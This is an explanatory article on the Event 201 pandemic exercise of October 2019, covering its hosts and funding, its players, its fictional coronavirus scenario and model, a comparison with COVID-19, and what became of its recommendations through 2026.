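# Event 201: the October 2019 pandemic tabletop exercise

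## Who ran Event 201 and what happened on the day

Event 201 was a pandemic exercise held at the Pierre hotel in New York on the morning of Friday, 18 October 2019. For three and a half hours, 15 leaders from business, government and public health discussed how the world should respond to a fictional coronavirus that no country could contain. The hosts were the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (the Center), a Baltimore think tank that works on epidemics and biological weapons; the World Economic Forum, best known for its annual meeting in Davos; and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. Less than three months later, China reported the first cases of COVID-19. The coincidence made a fairly specialised event famous, and some people took it as a sign that the organisers had known what was coming.

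According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201* page, the hosts wanted to illustrate where governments and companies would have to work together in a severe pandemic to limit the damage to economies and societies. They chose a tabletop exercise, a guided discussion in which participants decide how they would respond to a fictional crisis as it unfolds but deploy no people or equipment. The organisers write a scenario and present it in instalments, called injects. After each one, a moderator asks the participants what they would do.

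The Center meant Event 201 to educate senior leaders and to inform specialists and the general public, and it contrasts this with exercises that test a particular organisation's protocols. In a drill, for example, staff carry out one of their own organisation's procedures, such as opening an isolation ward, to find out whether it works. Larger exercises test whole systems. Between January and August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises on an influenza pandemic that tested the capacity of the federal government and twelve states. Its report concluded that states had trouble getting supplies from the federal government because there was no standard, well-understood way to request them. Event 201 could not have produced a finding like that because it did not test anyone's procedures.

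According to the Center, roughly 200 epidemic events occur worldwide each year, and most stay local or regional. The name "Event 201" refers to the next one after these, a severe pandemic that will happen sooner or later. The organisers also cited economic studies that put the average annual loss from pandemics at 0.7% of global GDP, or $570 billion.

### Three earlier exercises

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had run similar exercises before. Dark Winter, in 2001, simulated a smallpox attack on Oklahoma and ended with government and civil society close to breakdown, according to Arts House's *The Terrifying Lessons of a Pandemic Simulation*, a magazine account of the series. Atlantic Storm, in January 2005, also involved smallpox and terrorists, but this time former senior officials played heads of state. Clade X, held in Washington on 15 May 2018, was a day-long series of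 mock National Security Council meetings in which ten players took the parts of US government leaders, according to the Center's *Clade X*. HeraldNet's *This mock pandemic killed 150 million people* reported that Tom Inglesby, the Center's director, wanted to give the Trump administration's new decision-makers some "experiential learning". About 150 invited guests watched in a hotel ballroom, and Facebook carried a livestream.

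Event 201 kept the format of the earlier exercises, down to the hotel and the invited audience, but it brought in companies. The earlier exercises had been about governments, and mostly about national security. Event 201 was the first in the series to concentrate on the threat a pandemic poses to the world economy. In the trade magazine Contagion's *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics* (2019), Eric Toner, the physician who led the project at the Center, explained that the public sector may have the expertise, but the resources are mostly in private hands, by which he meant the drugs, the vaccines and the planes to carry them.

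### Hosts and money

The Center designed the exercise and the other two organizations joined it as hosts, according to the Center's *Annual Report 2019* (Miller, 2020). Toner led the team, with his colleagues Crystal Watson and Tara Kirk Sell as co-leads. The other hosts each supplied one exercise lead, Ryan Morhard for the World Economic Forum and Jeffrey French for the Gates Foundation. Toner told Contagion that an exercise of this kind takes more than a year of planning and costs "hundreds of thousands of dollars".

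The Center says the exercise was funded by the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker that was not among the hosts. It said the same before the exercise, in a media advisory sent through the press-release service Newswise and in a notice of 15 October 2019. Nobody had a reason at that time to play down the Gates Foundation's part.

In January 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $16 million for the Center over three years, a period that covers both the planning and the day of the exercise. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) describes the grant as mostly unrestricted and expects between $1.2 million and $1.5 million a year to go to the direct costs of projects. An exercise at Toner's price would use a large part of one year's project money without exceeding it. A second three-year grant followed in September 2019, too late to have paid for much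 of the preparation. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2019) now lists the amount as $20,192,755, describes the grant as general support for the Center's work, and does not mention Event 201.

Many later accounts nevertheless say that the Gates Foundation, or Bill Gates himself, paid for the exercise. A poster that circulated in Kenya accused Gates of funding the simulation on 19 October 2019, the day after it took place; the news site Business Today examined the accusation. The same assumption appears in a rebuttal, Lead Stories' *Pandemic Simulation Does NOT Prove Bill Gates Had Advance Knowledge* (2023), which opens by asking what "Bill Gates' sponsorship" of the exercise proves.

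The Gates Foundation publishes its grants, and some from these years went to Johns Hopkins. In November 2017 it gave the university's school of public health, which includes the Center, $25,000 to bring together people who work on pandemic preparedness. Gates Foundation's *Johns Hopkins University Bloomberg School of Public Health* (2017) lists the project as lasting two months, so it ended long before Event 201. A much larger grant, of $1,892,000, dates from September 2019, one month before the exercise, but Gates Foundation's *Johns Hopkins University Bloomberg School of Public Health* (2019) lists its topic as enteric disease, diagnostics and genomics, its term as 40 months, and its regions as Africa, the Americas and Asia.

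A third entry shows that the foundation has explicitly funded a pandemic exercise. In August 2022 it committed $671,845 to a grantee in Baltimore for a different tabletop exercise, planned for that October (Gates Foundation, 2022). A search of its database finds no such entry for Event 201. This is decent evidence that the foundation made no grant for Event 201, but it isn't conclusive. A search can miss an entry under an unexpected heading, and a list of grants leaves out what a foundation spends directly, on its own staff's time or travel. The Gates Foundation is also missing from the list of 2019 sponsors and collaborators in the Center's yearbook, which includes Open Philanthropy, the Rockefeller Foundation and several US government departments.

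The foundation's documented role was therefore as a co-host. It supplied one exercise lead and one player, and it issued recommendations jointly with the other two hosts in January 2020. Bill Gates is not listed as a player or as a member of the exercise team. He helped direct the foundation, along with Melinda Gates and Warren Buffett, and the Center's account describes no closer connection between him and the event.

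### The players

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2019) announced the exercise on 21 August, eight weeks ahead, with the date, the city and the names of all three hosts. The advisory on Newswise put the number of leaders taking part at 16, but the final list, in Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Players for Event 201, a pandemic exercise, include global business leaders* (2019), has 15. The medical supplier Henry Schein sent Brad Connett in place of its chief executive, Stanley Bergman, and Johnson & Johnson sent Adrian Thomas in place of its chief scientific officer, Paul Stoffels. Chokwe Ihekweazu, head of the Nigeria Centre for Disease Control, dropped out and nobody replaced him, which left no official of an African government among the players. Børge Brende, the president of the World Economic Forum, and Morhard still used the figure of 16 in their 2020 op-ed,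 Daily Maverick's *A New York simulation showed we weren't prepared for Covid-19*.

The largest group of participants came from business. Thomas ran global public health at Johnson & Johnson, and Connett headed Henry Schein's US medical business. Latoya Abbott of the hotel group Marriott, Martin Knuchel of Lufthansa and Eduardo Martinez of the UPS Foundation, the delivery company's charitable arm, came from travel and transport. Matthew Harrington of the public relations firm Edelman and Hasti Taghi of NBCUniversal came from communications and the media. The Center's phrase "global business leaders" slightly overstates the positions of some of them. With Bergman absent, no company was represented by its chief executive, and several participants were the people who would handle an outbreak inside their firms. Knuchel was Lufthansa's pandemic coordinator, and Abbott, a nurse practitioner by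 training, advised hotels on infectious disease.

Two players were senior government public health officials. George Gao, a virologist, was director-general of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention. Stephen Redd was a deputy director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and had led its response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. Avril Haines had been deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency and then deputy national security adviser under President Obama. Her presence and Gao's later attracted considerable suspicion.

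The remaining players came from finance and international aid. Lavan Thiru represented Singapore's central bank in New York, and Tim Evans had until recently run the World Bank's health work. Jane Halton, a former head of Australia's finance and health departments, took part as a board member of ANZ Bank. She also chaired the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds the development of vaccines against epidemic diseases. Sofia Borges came from the UN Foundation. Chris Elias, president of global development at the Gates Foundation, was the only player from a host organisation.

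### The morning at the Pierre

The programme ran from 8:45 to 12:30, with a break at about 10:15. Nearly 130 invited guests watched in the room. Anyone else could register for a livestream, but it carried only the scripted news bulletins and briefings. While the players talked, online viewers had a separate moderated discussion of the same questions. Reporters in the room could take photographs but could not record. Afterwards, the Center put about three hours of video online in five segments, including the players' conversations.

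Mike Ryan, who ran the World Health Organization's emergencies programme, opened the event by video. He called the large number of simultaneous health emergencies "a new normal" and did not expect epidemics to become rarer. The players then acted as a fictional Pandemic Emergency Board, keeping their real or former professional roles. Their task was to recommend measures to the world's governments and companies, though they could not order any. Inglesby moderated. Each round began with a recorded news broadcast and a live briefing from Center staff, who played the board's staff, and the players then had to respond.

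When the scenario began, the fictional disease, a relative of SARS that had started on Brazilian pig farms, was three months old and had infected more than 500,000 people. The board first discussed medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. In the scenario, no vaccine could be available within the first year, and the one antiviral drug, also invented, helped the sick but did little to slow the spread. The board had to consider how to get the drug to the people who needed it when countries that held supplies might well prefer to keep them.

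The board next discussed trade and travel. In the scenario, aircraft had carried the infection to Portugal, the United States and China, and then to many other countries. Governments banned travel, which crippled airlines and tourism. The board, which included representatives of a hotel group, an airline and a delivery company, faced an awkward choice between risking the spread of disease by keeping people and goods moving and accepting certain economic damage by stopping them. The hosts' own recommendations call for travel and trade to continue even in a severe pandemic.

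In Contagion's account of the scenario, the world economy was in "freefall" and markets had collapsed by the third discussion, which was on finance. Participants discussed which businesses, institutions and countries needed rescuing and who could pay. The fourth discussion covered communications, particularly false information about the disease and what governments, employers and media companies should do about it.

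Miller quotes two of the players but doesn't say in which round they spoke. Haines argued that spending on preparedness saves money later, and that the lack of mechanisms for handling a crisis as it happens is closely linked to the failure to spend that money. Evans, who was worried about coordination, said a sector-wide response will be less efficient than everyone hopes unless a standing mechanism already exists to bring the right people together. Both remarks are about what should exist before a pandemic begins, and offer little for handling the simulated one.

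An epilogue video followed the fourth discussion. By the end of the board's work, the fictional case count had passed 10 million. Cases in the scenario doubled every week, so growing from 500,000 to 10 million would take a little over four weeks, and the players seem to have dealt with only about a month of the crisis. The full scenario covers 18 months and 65 million deaths, and the players did not discuss most of it.

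The morning closed with a "hotwash", a review held straight after an exercise, while memories are fresh. The players were not scored. "There was nothing the players in this exercise could have done," Toner said in Gizmodo's *We're Not Ready for the Next Pandemic*, because in his view a serious pandemic, once it has started, will run much the same course whatever anyone does. Brende and Morhard later wrote in the Daily Maverick that the exercise had led to the sobering conclusion that the world was "woefully unprepared", though it is fairer to say that the Center's staff already believed this and wrote the scenario to illustrate it.

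## The fictional pandemic and how COVID-19 compared with it

The players faced Coronavirus Acute Pulmonary Syndrome (CAPS), an invented lung disease that its designers modelled largely on SARS. Toner told Gizmodo that the virus "was basically SARS on steroids." SARS, a real coronavirus disease, spread from China to more than two dozen countries in 2003. Health authorities stopped it, partly because people with SARS rarely infected others until they were obviously ill. But in *CAPS*, the exercise's fact sheet on the disease, Adalja and Warmbrod specified that people with mild symptoms could pass it on.

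In the scenario, the virus had lived in fruit bats for years and passed to domestic pigs, which became only slightly ill. One mutation let it infect pig farmers in Brazil, who seldom infected anyone else. Another let it spread efficiently between people. It moved through hospitals and clinics, then reached the crowded, poor districts of South American megacities, where the epidemic grew very quickly. Air travellers then carried it abroad, first to Portugal, the United States and China. Some countries controlled it for a time, but travellers kept bringing it back, and eventually no country could keep it under control.

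People fell ill five to seven days after infection, and about half of them needed hospital care. The only useful drug was extranavir, a fictional HIV medicine. With cases doubling every week at first and no vaccine in the first year, 65 million people had died after 18 months. By then the pandemic was beginning to slow because there were fewer people left to infect. According to the scenario text on the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's page, the pandemic would continue until there was an effective vaccine or until 80 to 90% of the world's population had been exposed. After that, CAPS would probably become endemic, circulating permanently and infecting most people in childhood.

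In the news bulletins and briefings, hospitals ran short of medicines, masks and ventilators. Global GDP was down 11% after one year and 25% by the second, according to *A Global Health Crisis in Four Parts*, an April 2020 account in the magazine Diplomatic Courier. In some places people refused to go to work, and travel and even the internet shut down. Conspiracy theories about health workers and minorities put both groups at risk of violence. A closing bulletin, described in Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump*, forecast financial turmoil for years or even a decade, and a loss of faith in government and the media that could last even longer.

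Bruns (2019), in *Finance in a Pandemic*, explained how the scenario arrived at its estimate that poorer countries would need $400 billion to keep their health systems going. Low- and middle-income countries, excluding China, India and Russia, had a combined GDP of about $14 trillion and typically spent 5% of it, or $700 billion, on health. Bruns assumed that they would need a bailout of slightly more than half that amount. Donors in the scenario raised only $100 billion, even though governments diverted 40% of their annual aid budgets and charities spent part of their endowments. The World Bank's real pandemic insurance scheme would have paid out $132.5 million for a coronavirus on this scale, about 0.03% of the $400 billion.

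### The model behind the 65 million deaths

*Event 201 Model* (2019), by Caitlin Rivers, an epidemiologist at the Center, describes the model that produced the case and death counts. It is dated 11 October, a week before the exercise. The Center must have added its opening disclaimer in 2020, because the disclaimer is about "2019-nCoV", an early name for the virus that causes COVID-19. Avian Flu Diary's *The JHCHS #Event201 (Fictional) CAPS Pandemic Scenario* (2019), a blog post from two days after the exercise, lists the same main parameters, so at least those did not change later.

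Models of this type sort a population into compartments by stage of infection and use differential equations to set how fast people move from one to the next. In the simplest version, new infections per day equal βSI/N, where S is the number of people still susceptible, I the number who are infectious, N the population, and β the rate at which an infectious person passes on the disease. As S shrinks, each infectious person meets fewer people who can catch the disease, and eventually the epidemic dies down.

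Rivers's model has six compartments. Two hold people who are infectious in the community, half with mild illness and half with severe illness. Everyone with mild illness recovers, while the severely ill either recover or die. After the first outbreak, in a large South American city, the model introduces the disease at random to 300 of the world's largest cities, with one to four imported cases in each. It adds cities at an accelerating rate to imitate spread by air travel.

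The model runs separately for each city, with parameters drawn at random from plausible ranges. One of these governs the basic reproduction number (R0), the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. R0 averages 1.7 and ranges from 1.1 to 2.6 between cities. The other important parameter is the case fatality risk (CFR), the share of cases that are fatal. It averages 14% for hospital patients but varies somewhat because health systems differ in how well they can treat large numbers of critically ill people. Since nobody in the model dies of mild illness, the CFR across all infections is 7%.

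A CFR depends on which infections count as cases. The exercise counted only severe ones, assuming that health authorities would miss many of the mild ones, so the 500,000 cases at the start of the morning represented about a million infections. Press reports gave a different fatality rate, 10%, which matches the exercise's projection of 30 million cases and three million deaths. This need not contradict Rivers, because deaths lag behind cases, and the ratio of deaths to cases is therefore lower while an epidemic is growing than it will eventually be.

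Rivers acknowledged that the model's main weakness was its core assumption that the outbreak continues on its course whatever happens. In real outbreaks, people change their behaviour, which tends to slow the spread. The exercise's bulletins showed people staying at home and governments banning travel, but none of this affected the number of infections. Toner's remark that the players could have done nothing may have been a sincere view of real pandemics, but in this one it was an assumption built into the model, not a result. Toner later told Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News from a Coronavirus Pandemic Model* (2020) that the model was "relatively crude", reasonably reliable for the first few months of the scenario and subject to very large errors after that. The figure of 65 million deaths comes from the end of the 18 months, where the model is least reliable.

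### What the parameters imply

Rivers gives no total for infections, but it can be estimated. If 14% of severe cases die, 65 million deaths require about 464 million severe cases. Severe cases are half of all infections, so the total is about 929 million, roughly 12% of the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019. The exercise reported only on the modelled cities, 300 around the world and 300 in the United States, which is why the share is so small for a pandemic that no country could control. Rivers called the scenario's numbers conservative for this reason and because they omit mild cases.

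Two standard formulas show how far such an epidemic would go within a single city. An epidemic stops growing once a share 1 − 1/R0 of the population is immune, a point known as the herd-immunity threshold. With an R0 of 1.7 this is about 41%. Infections don't stop there, because many people are still infectious when the peak arrives. The share z that eventually catches the disease satisfies

z = 1 − exp(−R0 z),

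which gives about 69%. If 929 million infections were 69% of the people in the modelled cities, those cities would have about 1.35 billion inhabitants, a plausible number for several hundred large cities.

If the same figures applied to the whole world, with 69% of people catching CAPS and 7% of those dying, about 370 million people would die, or nearly 5% of the world's population. Toner told Gizmodo that a real pandemic could kill 5 to 10% of humanity, which is much closer to this result than to the scenario's 65 million deaths (less than 1%).

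The weekly doubling is just about compatible with an R0 of 1.7 if each round of infections followed the previous one by roughly five to seven days. CAPS took about that long to cause symptoms, so people must have infected others almost as soon as they fell ill. The doubling could not have continued for long, because ten million cases doubling every week would exceed the world's population in ten weeks. The pandemic could last 18 months only if growth slowed, and the staggered start of the city epidemics would have helped to spread it out.

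The scenario's forecast that 80 to 90% of humanity would be exposed is harder to reconcile with the model. By the formula above, a single epidemic wave needs an R0 of about 2.0 to infect 80% of a population and about 2.6 to infect 90%. Some of the modelled cities had values that high, but the average city did not. "Exposed" may include people who met the virus without catching it. The figure may also include later infections, since the text describes a disease that continues "at some rate" after the first wave, and births or fading immunity would give it new people to infect. Or the writers may have chosen a round figure for a very contagious disease without checking it against the model. The figure did not affect the exercise, which ended before the scenario reached that point.

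### CAPS and COVID-19

| | CAPS in the scenario | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bats, then pigs, then farmers in Brazil | First reports from Wuhan, China; source still in dispute |
| Spread by people with mild or no symptoms | Yes, with mild symptoms | Yes, including people with no symptoms |
| R0 | 1.7 on average; 1.1 to 2.6 between cities | 2 to 2.5 in early estimates; higher for later variants |
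| Share of infected people who die | 7% | Well under 1% |
| Reported deaths at 18 months | 65 million | About 4 million |
| Excess deaths at 18 months | No figure | Roughly 10 million |
| Latest death totals | No figure after 18 months | Over 7 million reported; 22.1 million excess deaths, 2020–2023 |
| Vaccine | None in the first year | First authorisations after large trials in December 2020 |
| Economic loss | Global GDP down 11% after one year, 25% by the second | Global GDP down about 3% in 2020, with growth again in 2021 |
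| Long-term outcome | Probably an endemic childhood disease | Endemic, with repeat infections at all ages and most deaths among older people |

Reported COVID-19 deaths are far below the true number. Researchers get a fuller count from excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected without the pandemic. According to WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026), there were 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, about three times the 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths that countries reported. The most excess deaths occurred in 2021, at 10.4 million.

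WHO's figures do not stop at 18 months, so the table's figure is a rough interpolation from two editions of the estimate, which is good enough for the comparison. Asharq Al-Awsat's *WHO* reported an earlier estimate of 14.9 million excess deaths by the end of 2021, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. Subtracting the 10.4 million for 2021 leaves about 4.5 million for 2020, and adding half of the 2021 deaths gives roughly 10 million by mid-2021. In the scenario, CAPS killed about six times as many people as COVID-19 did in the same period, or about 16 times as many if only reported COVID-19 deaths are counted. Excess deaths also include people who died because hospitals were full, and the scenario gives no number for those.

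CAPS was less contagious than COVID-19 but killed more people because it was much deadlier. If half of the world's 8 billion people had caught COVID-19 by the end of 2023, WHO's estimate of 22.1 million excess deaths would equal about 0.55% of infections. More than half had surely caught it, so the true percentage was lower. Vaccines explain some of the difference in deadliness between the two diseases, but estimates of COVID-19's fatality rate from before vaccination also average well below 1%. At a fatality rate of 0.5%, the scenario's 929 million infections would have caused fewer than five million deaths.

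This was much less clear in March 2020, when Nautilus compared the exercise's 10% fatality rate with a published estimate of 5.7% for COVID-19. The COVID-19 estimate was so high because doctors were mostly finding the sickest patients. The same counting problem explains the difference between the 14% and 7% figures in Rivers's model.

Economists also expected worse than what happened. In June 2020 the World Bank forecast that global GDP would shrink by 5.2% that year, according to Boston College's *The Economic Impact of an Outbreak Webinar Update* (2020). The actual fall was closer to 3%. Both figures represent a severe recession, but they are far smaller than the 11% fall in the scenario. The gap is due partly to the difference in deaths and partly to rich governments' spending to support incomes, which far exceeded the $100 billion that donors found for CAPS.

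A pandemic as bad as the fictional one is still possible. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues estimated in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (2023) that a pandemic with COVID-19's death toll has a 2 to 3% chance of happening in any year. They illustrated their model with two simulated pandemics, one killing 12 million people and the other 80 million. Their simulations allow for vaccination and other control measures, which Rivers left out.

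### Whether the resemblance means anything

By late January 2020, people were asking the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security whether it had predicted the outbreak in China. The Center replied on 24 January, in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), that it had made no prediction and had said so during the exercise. It added that it was not forecasting 65 million deaths from the new virus, and that the inputs for the fictional virus were "not similar" to those of the real one.

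The organisers' denial that the exercise was a prediction is convincing, because a forecast would have had to say how likely the scenario was, and they gave no probability. Calling the two diseases "not similar" is a bit strong, though. Their fatality rates differed, which matters most for the death toll, but their R0 values were fairly close and people who were barely ill could spread both.

Many of the other similarities would have appeared in almost any scenario the Center wrote. Clade X, its exercise of the year before, used a laboratory-made virus of a different family that first appeared in Frankfurt and Caracas, according to HeraldNet. Scientific American's summary of that exercise still resembles a summary of 2020: travel bans failed, supplies ran short, hospitals filled up, and officials contradicted one another. Half of those infected had few or no symptoms. Anyone considering how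 a new respiratory virus would affect a connected world would predict most of these features, and the similarity involving bats follows from the choice of SARS as a model.

The choice of a coronavirus was more informative, though it had precedents. SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, had caused deadly outbreaks since 2002, and Nautilus calls a coronavirus "an obvious choice" for the exercise. But most official planning was still about influenza. Avian Flu Diary complained in October 2019 that nearly every American state plan assumed a fatality rate below 2%, effective antivirals and a vaccine after about six months. A scenario with a coronavirus and no vaccine expected soon was therefore useful.

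The best judgement in the scenario was to change SARS in the one respect that made it containable. Nautilus cites research on the outbreak in China that traced 79% of infections to people whose infections were undocumented. The article infers that most of them felt perfectly healthy, but that doesn't follow, because people with a cough who never get tested are undocumented too. Still, undetected spread made COVID-19 very hard to stop, and the designers of CAPS had identified this feature in advance.

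The scenario was less accurate about geography. In it, the disease spread rapidly in the poor districts of megacities, while COVID-19 overwhelmed hospitals in northern Italy and New York within months. Scientific American notes that biosecurity researchers had not expected the United States to be among the countries hit hardest, and that the exercises of the past two decades had missed the shortage of diagnostic tests.

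The vaccine assumption was also wrong, although only by a few weeks judged by the first authorisation, and most of the world's population had to wait well into 2021 or longer for a dose. The assumption was normal for 2019. *Clade X exercise presentation slides* (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2022) also put the wait at more than 12 months. Researchers had worked on a SARS vaccine for 15 years without producing a licensed one. Toner, of the Center, explained in 2019 that developing a vaccine takes a long time when it has no ready market. Such a market existed in 2020, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work.

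## The seven recommendations and what became of them

The three hosts published seven joint recommendations on 17 January 2020 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Call for Public-Private Cooperation for Pandemic Preparedness and Response*, 2020). Specialists already knew of the new disease, though few other people did, because China had reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December. WHO declared an international emergency 13 days after the recommendations were published. The text was probably written before its publication date. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Public-Private Cooperation for Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (2020), which sets out the recommendations in full, does not mention Wuhan, and its endnotes cite web pages accessed on 19 November and 5 December 2019.

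Nobody could have carried out any of the seven recommendations before COVID-19 spread, so the events of 2020 can show whether the hosts had identified real problems but are a poor test of the remedies. Governments later adopted policies similar to some of the recommendations. No known document traces those policies to Event 201, and most of the ideas were already common among people who worked on epidemics.

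### Using companies' capabilities

The hosts expected a severe pandemic to overwhelm governments, which would then need companies to move supplies and reach the public. Such partnerships raise many legal and organisational questions. Their first recommendation was that governments identify their most critical needs and finalise agreements with companies before the next large pandemic.

In 2020 governments mostly improvised. The US government's Project Airbridge, which began that March, paid to fly masks, gloves and gowns from overseas factories to private distributors. The distributors had to sell about half of the goods in areas the government chose. Henry Schein was one of the distributors and UPS flew some of the cargo; people from both had been players at Event 201. Members of Congress complained that they could not find out where the supplies went, a detail that an agreement made in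 advance could have settled. Responses to earlier crises were also improvised. The National Academies' *Public–Private Partnership Responses to COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* (2020) describes a June 2020 workshop at which Victor Dzau, president of the US National Academy of Medicine, listed partnerships that had grown out of past emergencies, including a group of companies that mobilised against Ebola.

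Officials have to negotiate agreements of this kind, and the White House now has few people to do so. In 2022 Congress created the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. Nikki Romanik, who helped lead it under President Biden, wrote in Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* that it once had more than 20 experts and included companies in its planning. Six staff remained when President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and all had left by the end of June. Romanik is not a neutral source, but other figures also show a decline. *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, put the staff at 15 in 2024 and two in July 2026.

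That summer the White House appointed Sara Brenner, a physician, to lead the office, according to the watchdog group American Oversight (2026). Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has since made her acting head of the Food and Drug Administration, according to CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post*, and it is unclear who runs the pandemic office now. The government has shown some signs of renewed interest. In October 2026 the health department advertised for members of its biodefence advisory board, according to ASPR's *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation’s Health Preparedness* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* describes a revival of biosecurity work prompted by fear of AI-assisted attacks.

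### International stockpiles

The second recommendation dealt with hoarding. The hosts warned that countries might be reluctant to share scarce medical supplies in a catastrophic outbreak, leaving poorer countries without any. WHO already had a virtual stockpile of influenza vaccine, consisting of contracts under which manufacturers agreed to supply doses on request. The hosts suggested extending this model to other vaccines and treatments. They also wanted countries with their own supplies or factories to commit to donating a share.

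The warning was accurate. In 2020 WHO, CEPI and the vaccine alliance Gavi set up COVAX, a scheme to buy COVID-19 vaccines and share them among countries. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than half. Rich countries had signed their own contracts early, often for more doses than their populations needed. India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, halted most exports in spring 2021 when its own epidemic surged.

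COVAX was quite close to the virtual stockpile that the hosts had in mind, so its trouble also counts against the recommendation. A manufacturer's promise is unreliable if the government of the country where it operates can block exports, and the hosts relied on governments to donate voluntarily.

The Pandemic Agreement, a treaty WHO member states adopted on 20 May 2025, is an attempt to make sharing more binding. Participating manufacturers would make about 20% of their production available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. But the agreement cannot take effect without an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which is to specify how countries share samples and genetic data and what they receive in return.

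Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reported on the dispute as the ninth round opened in November. African countries insist that access to pathogens and a share of the benefits must carry equal weight. They have proposed that samples and data stay with countries or regions, and that manufacturers sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before they get access. One counterargument is that companies can often obtain a virus's genetic sequence anyway. Pakistan's delegate replied that countries will share quickly only if they can see what they will get in return. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, an account from an advocacy group, shows that in September negotiators had still not agreed on how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential".

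Brazil's ambassador, who co-chairs the talks, reported considerable progress on access and benefits after the November round, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the World Health Assembly of May 2027 as the new target. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement. The United States, which left WHO in January 2026, is not expected to ratify it.

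The UN General Assembly adopted a political declaration on pandemics on 12 October 2026 (Decoster, *IHP news 902*, 2026). In the draft, *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (United Nations, 2026), governments acknowledge that inequities hindered access to COVID-19 products and look forward to a "timely conclusion" of the annex. For now, poor countries have no more legal claim to a share of pandemic vaccines than they had in 2020.

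### Travel and trade

The hosts were firmest on travel and trade, which they said "should be maintained even in the face of a pandemic". They argued that fear in past outbreaks had led to unjustified border measures, import bans and cancelled flights. They wanted health ministries to plan with airlines and shipping companies, and suggested protective equipment for transport workers, subsidies for critical routes and, in some cases, protection from legal liability.

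WHO gave similar advice on 30 January 2020, and governments ignored it. By late April practically every country had restricted travel.

The evidence on whether this helped is mixed. In a modelling study in *Science* in 2020, Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that the travel ban around Wuhan delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only three to five days, but cut the number of cases carried to other countries by nearly 80% until mid-February. In their model, even a 90% cut in travel to and from China did little unless countries also reduced transmission at home by half or more.

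New Zealand closed its border to nearly all non-residents on 19 March 2020, quarantined returning citizens and locked down. Together, these measures gave it time to vaccinate most adults by the end of 2021, when it had recorded only about 50 COVID-19 deaths. Late or partial closure seems to have gained very little time. The United States, for example, restricted travel from China in early February, but the virus reached New York mainly from Europe. New Zealand had the advantage of being an island country with few entry points, and closing the border badly hurt tourism and separated families. Still, its experience is hard to reconcile with a general rule that travel should continue during a pandemic.

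The exercise could not have helped the hosts weigh this, because travel bans had no effect on infections in its model. Others shared their view, however. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* (Rietveld, Hobson and colleagues, 2024) notes that some European pandemic plans had cautioned against border closures, and also against masks.

WHO still advises against blanket restrictions. By 24 November 2026, an epidemic of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola, had caused more than 12,000 reported cases and 5,900 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). When countries restricted travel to Uganda, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, objected that this hurt the economy and did little against the disease, according to allAfrica's *WHO Condemns Ebola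 Travel Restriction Against Uganda* (2026). In October Kenya confirmed its first imported case and began monitoring 55 contacts. allAfrica's *WHO Urges Kenya to Avoid Border Closures, Prioritise Screening and Contact Tracing* (2026) quotes Tedros as saying that "transparency should be rewarded, not punished" and reports that he advised Kenya to keep its borders open and rely on screening and contact tracing.

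His point about transparency applies to any disease, because a government that expects to be cut off has a reason to hide an outbreak. The point about screening depends on the disease. Screening can catch many people with Ebola because they generally become infectious only once they have symptoms, but it would miss a large share of people with COVID-19.

### Surge manufacturing

The fourth recommendation was that governments spend more on the capacity to develop and mass-produce vaccines, treatments and tests. The hosts particularly wanted new technologies that would allow manufacturing at many sites at once.

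The response to COVID-19 went best in vaccine manufacturing. Helped by early government orders, manufacturers made roughly 11 billion doses in 2021. But capacity that governments had prepared in advance did not always work. The US government had been paying Emergent BioSolutions since 2012 to keep a plant in Baltimore ready for a pandemic, and in early 2021 an ingredient mix-up at the plant ruined up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Production was also far more concentrated than the hosts had hoped, with African countries making about 1% of the vaccines they used.

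In 2021 CEPI proposed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. COVID-19 vaccines had taken about 11 months. The G7 governments endorsed the goal. CEPI's chair, Jane Halton, had been a player at Event 201, but that does not show the idea came from the exercise.

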